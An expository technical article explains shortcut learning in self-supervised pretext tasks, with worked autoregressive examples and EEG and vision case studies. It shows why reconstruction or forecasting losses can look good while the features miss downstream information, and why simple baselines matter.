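# Shortcut learning in self-supervised pretext tasks: when reconstruction and forecasting are solved through local correlation

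## Pretext tasks, useful features and shortcuts

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. An engineer makes a training task, called a pretext task, out of the data itself, for example by deleting part of each image and having the network fill it in. In learning to do this, the network develops features, which describe each image as a list of numbers. The engineer wants these features and uses the task only to get them. Shortcut learning happens when the network reaches a low error on the pretext task by an easy route, and its features contain little information about anything the engineer cares about. Images, video and recordings of brain activity are prone to it because neighbouring points in them are similar, so a network can often work out a hidden value from the values beside it.

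Pretext tasks are used because labels are expensive. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and thousands of hours of recordings exist. But before a network can learn sleep stages from them through supervised training, a trained person has to mark the stages in each night's recording. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026) describes the hope of pretraining one network on a very large unlabelled collection, then fitting only a light classifier for each new use.

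Training runs in two stages. In the first, usually two networks learn to solve a pretext task, whose targets come from the unlabelled data. The encoder turns the input into features, also called a representation, and the decoder turns the features into the prediction the task requires. The training algorithm adjusts both to lower the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the targets. Researchers "don't care about the pretext task itself", Arandjelović writes in *A tour of pretext tasks*, so long as it makes learning possible. Afterwards the engineer usually discards the decoder and keeps the encoder for the second stage, the downstream task, which is typically classification with a modest number of labels. The engineer can freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on its features, or fine-tune the encoder by continuing to train it on the labels. A classifier trained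 on frozen features is called a probe when the aim is to find out what the features contain. Freezing gives a cleaner test of pretraining, because fine-tuning mixes what the encoder learned in pretraining with what it learned from the labels.

Four pretext tasks matter most for signals of this kind. In denoising, the network recovers the original input from a copy with added noise. In masked-region prediction, it fills in a hidden part of the input, often more than half. In cross-hemisphere prediction, which is used for brain recordings, it predicts the signal from one half of the brain using the signal from the other. In forecasting, it predicts later values of a recording from earlier ones.

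### What makes a solution a shortcut

A shortcut is a way of reaching a low pretext loss that does not require the structure on which the downstream task depends. Some notation makes this more exact. Let x be one example, say four seconds of EEG. The pretext task turns x into a visible input v and a hidden target t. The encoder f computes features z = f(v), the decoder g computes a guess g(z), and training lowers the average error over all examples:

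L(f, g) = mean of ‖g(f(v)) − t‖²

Let L* be the lowest value that any pair of networks of this design could reach. The downstream task gives each example a label y, which plays no part in pretraining. Write S(z) for the score of a probe that predicts y from the features, and S(z₀) for the score of the same probe on a baseline, for instance on features from an encoder of identical design with random, untrained weights. The encoder has taken a shortcut with respect to y if

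L(f, g) ≈ L*, and yet S(z) ≈ S(z₀).

L* is unknown for real data, so researchers often report the reconstruction R² instead. This is one minus the squared error divided by the energy (the sum of squares) of the target, so 1 means a perfect reconstruction and 0 means one no better than predicting zero everywhere. The second condition also needs a safeguard, because every encoder will fail if x contains no information about y. The comparison should therefore include a network that learns directly from the labels, to show that the information is there.

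Because the definition includes y, the same encoder can have taken a shortcut with respect to one task but not another. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues provide a clear example. They pretrained an encoder on unlabelled clinical EEG by masked-region prediction, with three quarters of the signal hidden, then froze it and fitted the same kind of probe on two labelled collections. One is for sleep staging and the other is for motor imagery, where the classifier uses the EEG to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. The scores are Cohen's κ, which measures agreement between predicted and true classes after correcting for chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

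| | Sleep staging | Motor imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction R² | 0.215 | 0.890 |
| κ, pretrained encoder | 0.541 | 0.111 |
| κ, two untrained encoders | 0.090 and 0.045 | 0.111 and 0.105 |
| κ, small network trained on the labels | 0.537 | 0.440 |

On sleep, the pretrained features do as well as a network trained on the labels. On motor imagery, they do no better than the features of an untrained encoder, although the last row of the table shows that the signal holds a good deal of information about the imagined movement. The encoder nevertheless reconstructed the motor-imagery recordings far better than the sleep recordings. A likely reason is that the motor-imagery set has 22 closely spaced electrodes and the sleep set only six, so more near-copies of a hidden stretch remain visible in the motor-imagery recordings. The failure on motor imagery is only partial, because the result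 improves with a different probe. The probe in the table merges all electrodes into one feature vector. With a probe that keeps each electrode's features separate, the motor-imagery score rose to 0.305, against 0.181 and 0.199 for the untrained encoders. Whether the encoder appears to have learned a shortcut therefore depends on the probe as well as the task.

Some theory supports the idea that a representation can keep the features useful for one task and lose those useful for another. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, take a yes-or-no label, coded +1 and −1, and define η(x) as the expected label given the input x. Their quantity B measures how much of η a linear combination of the features can reproduce. B differs between tasks, so a representation learned from face photographs with randomly altered colours might have a high B for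 whether the person is smiling and a low B for hair colour. For suitably standardised features, they also prove a bound on the error of a simple classifier fitted on a few labelled examples. As the number of examples grows, the bound shrinks towards 1 − B but not below it, so more labels do not guarantee a way to make up for missing features. The main results concern methods that compare two altered views of the same image, and they apply to the reconstruction of raw signals only by analogy.

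In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut by the pretext task alone, without reference to any downstream task. For them, it is an easily learnable feature that predicts the pretext target and lets the network stop learning once it has found it. They argue that an engineer who pretrains an encoder rarely knows how it will be used later, and that for any such feature somebody could think up a task that needs it. For example, a watermark is a nuisance for an object classifier but is exactly what a watermark detector needs.

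That is a fair warning against automatically deleting easy features, but as a definition it also includes easy features that are the right ones. *Uncovering the structure of clinical EEG signals with self-supervised learning* (2020) trained networks to tell whether two windows of an EEG recording were close together or far apart in time. The researchers think this task probably works through autocorrelation, the correlation of a signal with itself at a nearby time. They designed the task with sleep in mind, where stages last long enough that neighbouring windows usually share one, so this easy feature was also informative about the label.

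### Overfitting, collapse and spurious correlation

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of shortcuts in machine learning, focusing mostly on supervised classifiers. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. In its toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned to classify by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved.

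Shortcut learning differs from overfitting. An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so it does badly on new examples from the same source, whereas a network that relies on a shortcut does well on them. In a pretext task, a network that fills in hidden EEG by copying from the neighbouring electrode will do so just as successfully on new recordings, so the held-out loss normally used to detect overfitting will not reveal the problem at any point in training.

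In representation collapse, a separate failure from shortcut learning, the encoder maps every input to the same feature vector, so the features cannot distinguish one input from another. The risk is greatest in methods that train an encoder to give two altered views of an image the same features, since a constant output meets that objective perfectly. Such methods therefore include safeguards against collapse. The survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026) mentions asymmetric predictors and stop-gradients, which treat the two views differently during training, and Luthra and colleagues require in their analysis that the features vary and do not correlate with each other. In a reconstruction task, collapse would immediately show up as a high loss, because the decoder would have to produce the same output for every input. Shortcut features do vary between inputs and can hold plenty of information,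 but not the information needed to predict the label.

Shortcuts in pretext tasks most closely resemble spurious correlations in supervised learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Such a network predicts the label for the wrong reason, and the mistake shows when the data change. A pretext shortcut involves no label, and its cue need not be an accident of the dataset. Neighbouring moments of an EEG are similar in every hospital, so moving to new data will not expose the problem. It appears only when someone tries to use the features for another task.

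Geirhos and colleagues remark that learning to generate data forces a network to model every variation in it, which alone need not yield features that help downstream. Their general advice also applies to pretext tasks: never credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result, and try simple baselines, which may turn out surprisingly strong. For a pretext task, the natural baseline is a fixed rule that involves no learning, such as copying the last value or interpolating between neighbours, scored on the same targets as the network.

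### The founding example: guessing where a patch belongs

Shortcut learning appeared early in self-supervised vision. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut pairs of neighbouring 96-by-96-pixel patches from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, ignoring the labels. They trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first, such as directly above or below and to the left. They reasoned that a network has to recognise something like a cat to know that a patch with an ear goes above a patch with an eye. Two copies of one encoder processed the patches separately, and only two layers received input from both, so the network had to do most of its processing on each patch alone.

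The researchers considered shortcuts from the start. They rejected an earlier idea, training the network to tell real photographs from photographs with one patch swapped in from elsewhere, because colour and lighting alone would be enough to solve it. Two patches from the same photograph share colour and lighting, but a texture or edge that crosses the border between them can still reveal their arrangement, so the researchers left a gap of 48 pixels, half a patch, between the patches. Because long lines can span a gap, the researchers also shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

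This was not enough, because some of the patches the network treated as similar came from the same place in their photographs regardless of what they showed. The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different wavelengths slightly differently, and in some cameras the green channel is slightly shrunk towards the centre of the image relative to red and blue. The colour fringe along an edge therefore depends on where the edge lies in the frame. A network that detects the fringe can locate each patch in the frame and then easily work out the relative position of two patches.

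To test the explanation, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict a patch's absolute coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They tried two remedies. The first, which they called projection, removes the green–magenta component of every pixel by multiplying the pixel by B = I − aᵀa/(aaᵀ), where a = [−1, 2, −1] is the green–magenta direction in red, green and blue. A pure green pixel (0, 1, 0) becomes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), a grey. The second drops two of the three colour channels at random and replaces them with faint noise. The two performed about equally well. With projection, the error in the coordinate test rose to 0.321, still below 0.371, so either some of the cue survived or measuring the network only on its best tenth of images understates its error.

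The same project also ran into collapse. Early on, the network gave equal probabilities to all eight positions, and the activations in its upper layers went to zero. Batch normalisation fixed this by forcing activations to differ between examples. The collapse was obvious from the pretext predictions, but the network's use of lens aberration was not. An overfitting check would not have revealed it either. The finished network scored 39.5% on its training images and 40.3% on held-out ones, because photographs in both sets were taken through lenses and so shared the same cue.

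With the fixes in place, pretraining produced useful features. It raised the object-detection score (mean average precision on Pascal VOC 2007) from 39.8% to 45.7% with projection and 46.3% with colour dropping, while pretraining on ImageNet's human labels gave 54.2%. The paper has no detection score for a network pretrained without a colour fix, so it does not show how much harm the aberration did. Minderer and colleagues later measured the harm in an artificial setting. They used small images and a different pretext task, predicting how far an image had been rotated, and added a colour shift that revealed the image's orientation. A ten-class classifier on the resulting features recognised 19.3% of objects, compared with 81.8% when the images had no added shift.

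Predicting patch position is now mostly of historical interest. After 2015, researchers introduced jigsaw puzzles made of patches, colouring of grey images and the rotation task, which brought new shortcuts, such as watermarks that showed which way was up. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (Mundhenk, Ho and Chen, 2018) returned to the patch task and the problem of chromatic aberration, and Minderer and colleagues trained a second network to remove shortcut cues automatically. EEG researchers also adopted the jigsaw task, according to the survey *Self-supervised Learning for Electroencephalogram* (2024).

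*Lifelong Representations* describes the three approaches that vision models mostly use today. Contrastive methods pull together the features of two altered views of one image and push apart those of different images. Non-contrastive methods only pull features together. Masked modelling hides part of the image and trains the network to reconstruct it, and masked prediction is also the usual choice for large EEG models. A masked autoencoder, the best-known model of this type in vision, divides the image into a grid and hides a large share of the squares at random, so a hidden square often touches a visible one. Doersch and colleagues had used a 48-pixel gap between patches to avoid this contact.

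## How correlation in space and time gives the answer away

How much a network gains from such contact depends on how strongly neighbouring values correlate and how far the hidden values are from the visible ones. One can calculate both effects exactly for a simple artificial signal.

### An example that can be solved on paper

Take a sequence in which each value is a slightly shrunken copy of the one before it, plus some fresh random noise:

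x_t = ρ·x_{t−1} + e_t, with ρ = 0.95

This is a first-order autoregressive signal. The noise e_t has mean zero and does not depend on anything earlier. Giving it a variance of 1 − ρ² = 0.0975 makes the signal's variance 1, because ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. Each step multiplies the correlation by ρ, so values k steps apart have correlation ρᵏ.

Researchers in image compression model a row of pixels with this signal. *DCT Approximations Based on Chen's Factorization* (2022) uses the same covariance formula, ρᵏ, and *Data-independent Low-complexity KLT Approximations for Image and Video Coding* (2021) gives ρ = 0.95 as the usual assumption for adjacent pixels in natural images.

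Predicting zero everywhere would give a squared error of 1, so the reconstruction R² is simply one minus the error. Suppose first that the pretext task is to forecast the next value. Copying the last value gives an average squared error of

E(x_t − x_{t−1})² = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 0.10

which is an R² of 0.90 without any learning. A slightly better rule multiplies the last value by some number a. Its error is 1 − 2aρ + a², which is smallest at a = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ² = 0.0975. This is exactly the variance of the fresh noise, which nothing earlier in the signal can predict. A neural network of any size would therefore do no better than this rule, which has one number in it.

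Now hide a single value and leave both its neighbours visible, as a masked-prediction task might. By symmetry the best linear rule gives both neighbours the same weight w, and its error is

E(x_t − w(x_{t−1} + x_{t+1}))² = 1 − 4wρ + 2w²(1 + ρ²)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = ρ/(1 + ρ²) = 0.499, for an error of (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) = 0.051, or an R² of 0.95. Values further away do not reduce the error further, because the interior rows of the inverse covariance matrix contain only −ρ, 1 + ρ² and −ρ, with zeros everywhere else (*Karhunen-Loève Transforms of Autoregressive Windows Based on Matched Symmetry Groups*, 2026). A plain average of the two neighbours, with no fitting, has an error within about two millionths of the best possible.

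Predictions get worse quickly with distance. The best forecast k steps ahead is ρᵏ times the last value, with an R² of ρ²ᵏ. At 20 steps, ρ²⁰ is 0.358 and the R² is 0.13. For a hidden value whose nearest visible neighbors are d steps away on each side, ρᵈ replaces ρ in the interpolation formula.

| Task | Rule | Squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | Copy the last value | 0.100 | 0.90 |
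| Next value | 0.95 × last value | 0.0975 | 0.90 |
| One hidden value | Average of both neighbours | 0.051 | 0.95 |
| Middle of 19 hidden values | 0.44 × each of the two nearest visible values | 0.472 | 0.53 |
| 20 steps ahead | Copy the last value | 1.283 | −0.28 |
| 20 steps ahead | 0.358 × last value | 0.871 | 0.13 |

Doersch and colleagues left a gap of 48 pixels between patches, which in this model reduces the correlation to 0.95⁴⁸ = 0.085, so a pixel on one side would explain less than 1% of the variance of a pixel on the other. Photographs also contain long edges and color fringes from the lens, which a first-order model leaves out, and these cues still caused trouble.

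Widening the gap makes the task harder, but a network can still learn only how fast correlation decays, because this signal has no other structure. The highest possible R² at 20 steps is 0.13, and even a network that reaches it has learned nothing more. A low pretext score therefore does not show that a task avoids the shortcut. A harder task can help only if real data contain longer-range structure that the network could use instead.

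### Where the correlation comes from

In photographs, nearby pixels are correlated mostly because they show the same surface. A wall or a cheek covers many pixels and its brightness changes gradually, so large jumps between adjacent pixels happen mainly at edges. In video, pixels are also correlated over time. At 25 frames a second, consecutive frames are 40 milliseconds apart and most of the scene has hardly moved, so copying the previous frame gets most pixels nearly right.

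Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which responds to neural activity over several seconds and so smooths out faster changes. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in a simulation in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*. They generated activity in eleven connected brain regions, then turned the same activity into fMRI signals using blood responses that peaked after about 2, 6 or 10 seconds. A linear regression predicted each signal from the stimulus and the signal's last eight measurements, taken one second apart. Its short-range predictions correlated almost perfectly with the signal for the two slower responses, but not when it predicted the neural activity directly. A version without the stimulus did about as well at short range, so recent values alone were enough.

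Because the neural activity was identical in every condition, the extra predictability must have come from the simulated blood response. The simulated brain was simple and linear, but recordings from people watching films gave similar results. In three datasets, regression on past values alone predicted up to four measurements ahead nearly as well as regression on both past values and the film.

In EEG the strongest source of correlation is volume conduction, the spread of electric current through the brain, skull and scalp. Each electrode picks up a mixture of many sources, and neighbouring electrodes pick up similar mixtures. Warner, Mago and colleagues (2026), in *ZUNA1.1*, put the blur at roughly an average over more than a billion neurons per electrode. *Cross-Subject Intracranial EEG Reconstruction from Scalp Recordings Using Multi-Scale Cross-Attention Transformers* (2026) gives the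 usual equation:

x(t) = L·y(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the activity of the sources inside the head, x(t) is the set of scalp voltages and ε(t) is measurement noise. The matrix L, called the lead field, describes how strongly each source reaches each electrode. For example, suppose two independent sources each have variance 1. Electrode A receives 0.8 of the first and 0.6 of the second, and electrode B receives 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second. Both electrodes have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Electrode A therefore predicts electrode B with an R² of 0.92, although the sources are independent.

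Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani (2026), in *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings*, used linear regression to reconstruct each electrode's signal from the other electrodes at the same moment in real recordings. They scored the reconstructions by distance correlation, a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.908 for 61 scalp electrodes on 15 people, and 0.553 for electrodes implanted inside the skulls of 12 epilepsy patients, where signals mix much less. The two groups also differed in electrode layout and in what the people were doing, so volume conduction need not explain the whole difference. Adding copies of the other signals delayed by up to 60 milliseconds raised the scalp score only to 0.910, which is consistent with signals mixing almost instantly. The score fell as they withheld more of the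 nine nearest electrodes, but it stayed above zero. Even with all nine withheld, regression weights fitted on one person gave 0.783 on another. Because the weights carried over between people, they probably reflect the shape of the head and the layout of the cap more than anything a particular person was thinking.

Correlation in EEG also fades much faster in time than in space. Guetschel, El Ouahidi and colleagues (2026), in *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?*, found that the squared correlation of a channel with itself drops below about 0.2 within two seconds, while the correlation between channels stays noticeable across the whole scalp. They describe masked prediction as trivial when the mask hides one electrode at a time. They attribute this in one passage to the signal from the same electrode at neighbouring moments, and in another to the signal from other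 electrodes at the same moment. Such a mask leaves some of each signal visible, so a network could use either.

The reference electrode also adds correlation between EEG channels, because each channel is the potential at one electrode minus the potential at a reference. If all the potentials were independent with variance 1, every channel would have variance 2, and any two channels would share the reference's variance of 1, so their correlation would be 0.5. Many researchers instead subtract the average of all electrodes. The channels then add up to zero at every moment, so if a pretext task hides a single channel, that channel is exactly minus the sum of the others. If the task hides several channels, the visible ones still determine their sum. Rescaling each channel separately makes this harder to exploit, because the channels are no longer on a common scale.

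*PhyMind* (2026), an EEG model whose design builds in the physics of the head, uses the average reference where it can and keeps a single scale for all channels. The paper presents hiding whole channels as an advantage, on the grounds that predicting a channel from its neighbours is the problem that the lead field solves. This is a reasonable way to teach a network about the head, but the lead field is the same whether the person imagines moving the left hand or the right, so a network can learn it without learning to tell the two apart.

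Finally, EEG has much more power at low frequencies than at high ones. Its spectrum falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, and narrower peaks for the brain's rhythms sit on top of this background. Strong correlation between neighbouring moments and a falling spectrum are two descriptions of one property, as the autoregressive signal shows. Its power at angular frequency ω is

S(ω) = (1 − ρ²)/(1 − 2ρ cos ω + ρ²)

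which for ρ = 0.95 is about 1,500 times larger at the slowest frequency than at the fastest. The lowest tenth of the frequency range holds about 90% of the variance.

*A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (Bindra and Panwar, 2026) reports that the height and steepness of the background change with alertness, age, illness and recording conditions. A feature that follows the slope can therefore be useful for classifying sleep, even if it helps little in identifying which hand a person imagines moving.

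### How a small loss can hide a large omission

A squared-error loss weights each part of the signal by its variance. Suppose the target is t = b + s, where s is the part that depends on the label and b is everything else, independent of s. Let t have variance 1 and s a variance of 0.001. One network predicts b as well as anyone can and ignores s completely. Another predicts b equally well and also predicts s perfectly. Their errors are

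ignoring s: E(b − b̂)² + 0.001

including s: E(b − b̂)²

where b̂ is the prediction of b. Everything the label contributes to the target is worth 0.001. In the autoregressive example with one hidden value, averaging the neighbours lowers the error from 1 to 0.051, and learning the label as well could lower it to 0.050 at best. The R² would go from 0.949 to 0.950. In the definition of a shortcut, this is the gap that "L ≈ L*" allows: a loss can be extremely close to the lowest possible one while the network misses the only component that matters downstream.

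Small shares like this are plausible in EEG because power falls with frequency. If power falls as 1/f² between 0.5 and 45 Hz, a common range for filtered recordings, 96% of the variance lies below 10 Hz and only about 2% lies in the beta range (13 to 30 Hz), where imagined movement changes the brain's rhythms. With a gentler 1/f slope, the beta range would hold 19%. The share that matters to a motor-imagery classifier is smaller than either figure, because the classifier depends on how beta strength changes over particular parts of the head. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' encoder reached an R² of 0.890 on motor imagery, which leaves 11% of the energy unexplained, more than enough to contain every difference between the imagined movements.

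Sleep recordings are a more favourable case because deep sleep produces large slow waves, which dominate the variance. A network can hardly lower its loss on these recordings without representing something related to the sleep stage. This probably helps explain why the same encoder did well on sleep staging even though its R² was only 0.215.

The argument limits how much the loss can fall, but it does not prove that the network will ignore the label. If the visible input reveals s at all, a network at the true minimum has to predict it, and long enough training might reach that minimum. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, note that squared error puts most of the loss on high-variance components, and that the 1/f background carries most of the low-frequency variance in EEG. They say it is widely conjectured that networks also devote most of their capacity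 to those components, but they did not test this. Work they cite on linear networks gives the conjecture some theoretical support, because gradient descent in those networks learns the strongest input–output relationships first. One EEG model, REVE, uses absolute error instead of squared error, partly to make training less sensitive to noise and outliers. This reduces the influence of occasional large errors, but a weak component under a lot of unpredictable signal still makes little difference to the loss.

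The calculation also assumes that the label adds something to the target, but a label can instead change how the visible and hidden parts relate. For example, the target might equal the visible value for one label and minus the visible value for the other. The average target is zero for both labels, so the label alone explains none of the variance, but a network must infer the label from the rest of the input to predict the target. Learning the label then removes almost all of the loss. Neighbouring pixels and electrodes rarely behave this way, because their correlation has the same sign whatever the label is.

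Denoising researchers face the same difficulty. *Task-Oriented Learning for Automatic EEG Denoising* (2025) points out that the task-related part of an EEG is often weak and mixed with noise, so measures of reconstruction quality may not show whether denoising preserved it. The paper therefore trains a classifier on the cleaned signal to test what it can still recognise.

### Baselines that need no learning

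Since a fixed rule can reach an R² of 0.95, a pretext score means little without the score of such a rule on the same targets. The simplest rule is persistence, which copies the last visible value or, in video, the last frame. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the visible values on either side of a gap. Both rules use only values along time, or along a single row or column of an image.

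For a missing EEG electrode, the standard rule is spherical-spline interpolation, which treats the head as a sphere and fits a smooth surface through the voltages at the working electrodes. *Normative Deviation Modeling for EEG-based Depression Detection* (2026), which uses the method to convert 128-electrode recordings to a 19-electrode layout, gives the formula for the voltage at any position p:

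f(p) = c₀ + Σⱼ cⱼ·g(‖p − pⱼ‖)

The positions pⱼ are those of the working electrodes, and g is a fixed function that decreases smoothly with distance. At each moment the software solves a small set of linear equations for the coefficients c₀ and cⱼ, so that the surface passes through, or close to, the measured voltages. Because these steps are linear, the estimate for a missing electrode is a weighted sum of the others, and the weights depend only on the electrode positions. The rule uses no training data and no measurements from other moments, so it cannot fill a stretch where every electrode is missing. Interpolation in time is the right comparison for such stretches.

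Warner and colleagues compare their 380-million-parameter model with spherical spline interpolation. The model usually does better, but not on one sleep dataset with a fifth of the electrodes missing. Their loss covered the visible parts of the signal as well as the hidden ones, and a network can reproduce the visible parts by copying them, which is even simpler than interpolating. They therefore cut the weight of the visible parts to a tenth.

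A useful way to report the comparison is the share of the baseline's error that the network removes:

skill = 1 − (network's error)/(baseline's error)

On the single-hidden-value task, a network with an error of 0.050 has an R² of 0.95 but a skill of only about 2%. The baseline has to suit the task. Copying the last value to predict 20 steps ahead does worse than predicting zero, so a network could beat that baseline by a wide margin and still have learned nothing. Predicting the average is also a weak baseline at short range. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) measures how well summaries of past EEG predict the signal 1 to 60 seconds later. Its reference that always outputs the average training target had the worst score at every horizon.

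Where fixed rules are too weak a baseline, a linear regression on the visible values is stricter, although it needs fitting. *EEG-World* (2026), which forecasts the EEG of people watching videos, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A linear model that used only the video reached a correlation of 0.04 with the recorded signal, against 0.23 for one that also used the preceding EEG. A forecaster compared with the video-only model would appear several times better than it was. *EEG-World* also reports how many seconds longer the forecaster takes than the baseline to fall to the same accuracy, which is easier to interpret than a difference in correlation.

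*LITcoder* (2025), a software library for predicting brain responses from stimuli such as text, includes a baseline built from time alone. Each moment gets a set of features, and the similarity between the features at times i and j falls as exp(−|i − j|/ℓ), where ℓ sets how slowly it fades. This is the ρᵏ of the autoregressive signal, with ρ = exp(−1/ℓ). The features contain nothing about the stimulus, so their score measures how much closeness in time can produce by itself.

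## Denoising and masked-region prediction

Filling a small gap in a signal requires only a fixed rule, and reproducing a signal with no gap is even simpler because the network can copy its input. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the whole input. To prevent copying, engineers usually make the encoder output fewer numbers than it receives. The encoder then has to discard some information, and how useful the features are depends on what it discards.

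### Reproducing the whole input

The best linear encoder and decoder can be derived exactly. Suppose the input has three independent parts with variances 10, 3 and 1, and the encoder can keep only two numbers. Leaving out a part adds its variance to the squared error, so the best encoder keeps the parts with variances 10 and 3 and reaches an R² of 13/14, or 0.93. It drops the third part even if the label depends only on that part. For real inputs, whose parts are not independent, principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated directions and sorts them by variance, and a linear autoencoder with k features keeps the k directions with the largest variance. In the autoregressive signal these are roughly the slowest waves, so the features amount to a smoothed copy of the signal.

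Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested how well photographs can be classified from the components that matter most for reconstruction. They reduced the small photographs in TinyImagenet to their leading components, which carried 90% of the pixel variance, and trained a supervised classifier on them. It reached 45% accuracy. A classifier trained on the trailing components, which carried only 20% of the variance, reached 55%. (The two sets overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) When images had no background, reconstruction and classification needed much the same components, even for a representation a fifth the size of the input. Backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all increased the mismatch between the components the two tasks needed.

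These classifiers learned directly from filtered pixels, so the experiment shows where the information about the object lies, not what a trained autoencoder keeps. Balestriero and LeCun therefore followed several deep autoencoders through training. The networks reproduced the leading components early and the trailing ones much later, which fits the slow improvement of such models on recognition tasks long after their reconstructions look good. Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes. The two networks in a pair were identical, except that one also had to classify the images from its features during training. Both reached the same reconstruction error on training and test images, yet classification accuracy at a given error ranged from 50% to almost 90%, so reconstruction error could not identify the better network. Since one network could learn both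 sets of features, the plain autoencoder missed the useful ones because its training objective didn't require them, not because it lacked capacity.

### Removing noise

In denoising, copying no longer gives a perfect score, because the input contains noise and the target does not. But light noise makes the task hardly more demanding. Take the autoregressive signal with ρ = 0.95 and add independent noise of variance 0.1 to every value. Copying the noisy value gives a mean squared error of 0.100, or an R² of 0.90. A weighted sum of the noisy value (weight 0.5) and its two neighbours (weight 0.24 each) lowers the error to 0.050. The best linear rule, given an endless recording on either side, reaches 0.045. A network that smooths over three values can therefore do almost as well as any denoiser here by learning only that neighbouring values are similar.

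Heavier noise makes the task harder but does not necessarily change which features the encoder learns. Balestriero and LeCun prove that in a linear network, adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every input value does not affect how well the features serve any later task. The three-part example shows why. If a part has variance v and the noise has variance σ², the best linear estimate of the part multiplies its noisy value by v/(v + σ²) and lowers the error by v²/(v + σ²). With σ² = 1, keeping the three parts lowers the error by 9.1, 2.3 and 0.5 respectively. With σ² = 100, the reductions are 0.91, 0.09 and 0.01. The order is the same at every noise level, so the encoder keeps the same two parts, and a later classifier can undo the shrinking. The proof covers only linear networks, and a deep network might use more context to remove heavy noise. But it shows that noise alone cannot be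 relied on to turn an encoder towards small, informative components.

### What reconstruction leaves out of EEG

In EEG, the large components are mostly slow. *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks* (Aquilué-Llorens, Puigseslloses and colleagues, 2026) used artificial recordings for four groups of simulated people, from healthy to demented. In one set of recordings, the alpha rhythm slowed from 12 Hz to 8 Hz across the groups. In the other, the alpha rhythm was the same for everyone and a faster rhythm slowed from 32 Hz to 28 Hz. The researchers trained three kinds of autoencoder without masking. The autoencoders captured the slowing of alpha but were biased against higher frequencies, which the researchers attribute to using squared error on signals whose power falls with frequency. Larger representations reduced the bias but made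 the features less compact and the decoder less stable at generating new signals. If anything, the test was easier than real EEG, because the fast and slow rhythms had equal height, while fast rhythms in real EEG are much weaker.

Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aperiodic and Low-Frequency Spectral Bias in Reconstruction based EEG Foundation Models*, looked for the same bias in three large pretrained models, LaBraM, CBraMod and CSBrain. CBraMod and CSBrain learned by reconstructing masked stretches of raw EEG, and LaBraM by predicting discrete codes that represent the masked stretches. The researchers argue that the 1/f background (the aperiodic component) carries far more variance than the rhythms on top of it, so it should determine most of the change in a network's weights during training.

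To test this they generated five-second signals on a single electrode, with the spectrum

S(f) = 10ᵃ/fᵇ + 10ᶜ·exp(−(f − f₀)²/(2w²))

The first term is the background, with height a and steepness b. The second is a rhythm with frequency f₀, power c and width w. They varied one of these quantities at a time over 1,000 signals, passed the signals through each frozen encoder, and fitted a linear regression to recover the quantity from the features. The regression recovered the background's height and steepness well in all three models. It could not reliably recover the rhythm's frequency. It recovered the rhythm's power at 10 Hz, but less well as the frequency rose towards 50 Hz.

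The range of powers was the same at every frequency, so the weakness of fast rhythms in real EEG cannot explain this result directly. The most likely explanation is that the models learned from real recordings to give little weight to fast activity. A linear regression can also miss information that the features encode nonlinearly, and single-electrode signals with an unchanging rhythm are very different from the models' training data.

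The researchers then fitted linear probes to real recordings, separately to classify what the person was doing and to identify the person. The table gives the range of Cohen's κ across the three models. The task in the error-response set is to detect whether a person's brain reacted to a computer's mistake. This reaction appears as an event-related potential (ERP), a brief response that follows an event.

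| Recordings | Electrodes or channels | κ, task | κ, person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, 9 people | 22 | 0.27–0.34 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Real and imagined movement, 109 people | 64 | 0.21–0.30 | 0.68–0.94 |
| Error responses, 26 people | 56 | 0.21–0.28 | 0.80–0.92 |
| Sleep staging | 2 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.19–0.26 |

In the three brain–computer interface datasets, the features identify the person much better than the task. In the sleep data, they identify the sleep stage better than the person, which fits the variance argument because sleep stages differ in large slow waves. But the sleep data also have only two channels, and Kommineni and colleagues point out that many electrodes make people easier to tell apart by the spatial pattern of their signals. So we can't attribute the reversal to frequency alone.

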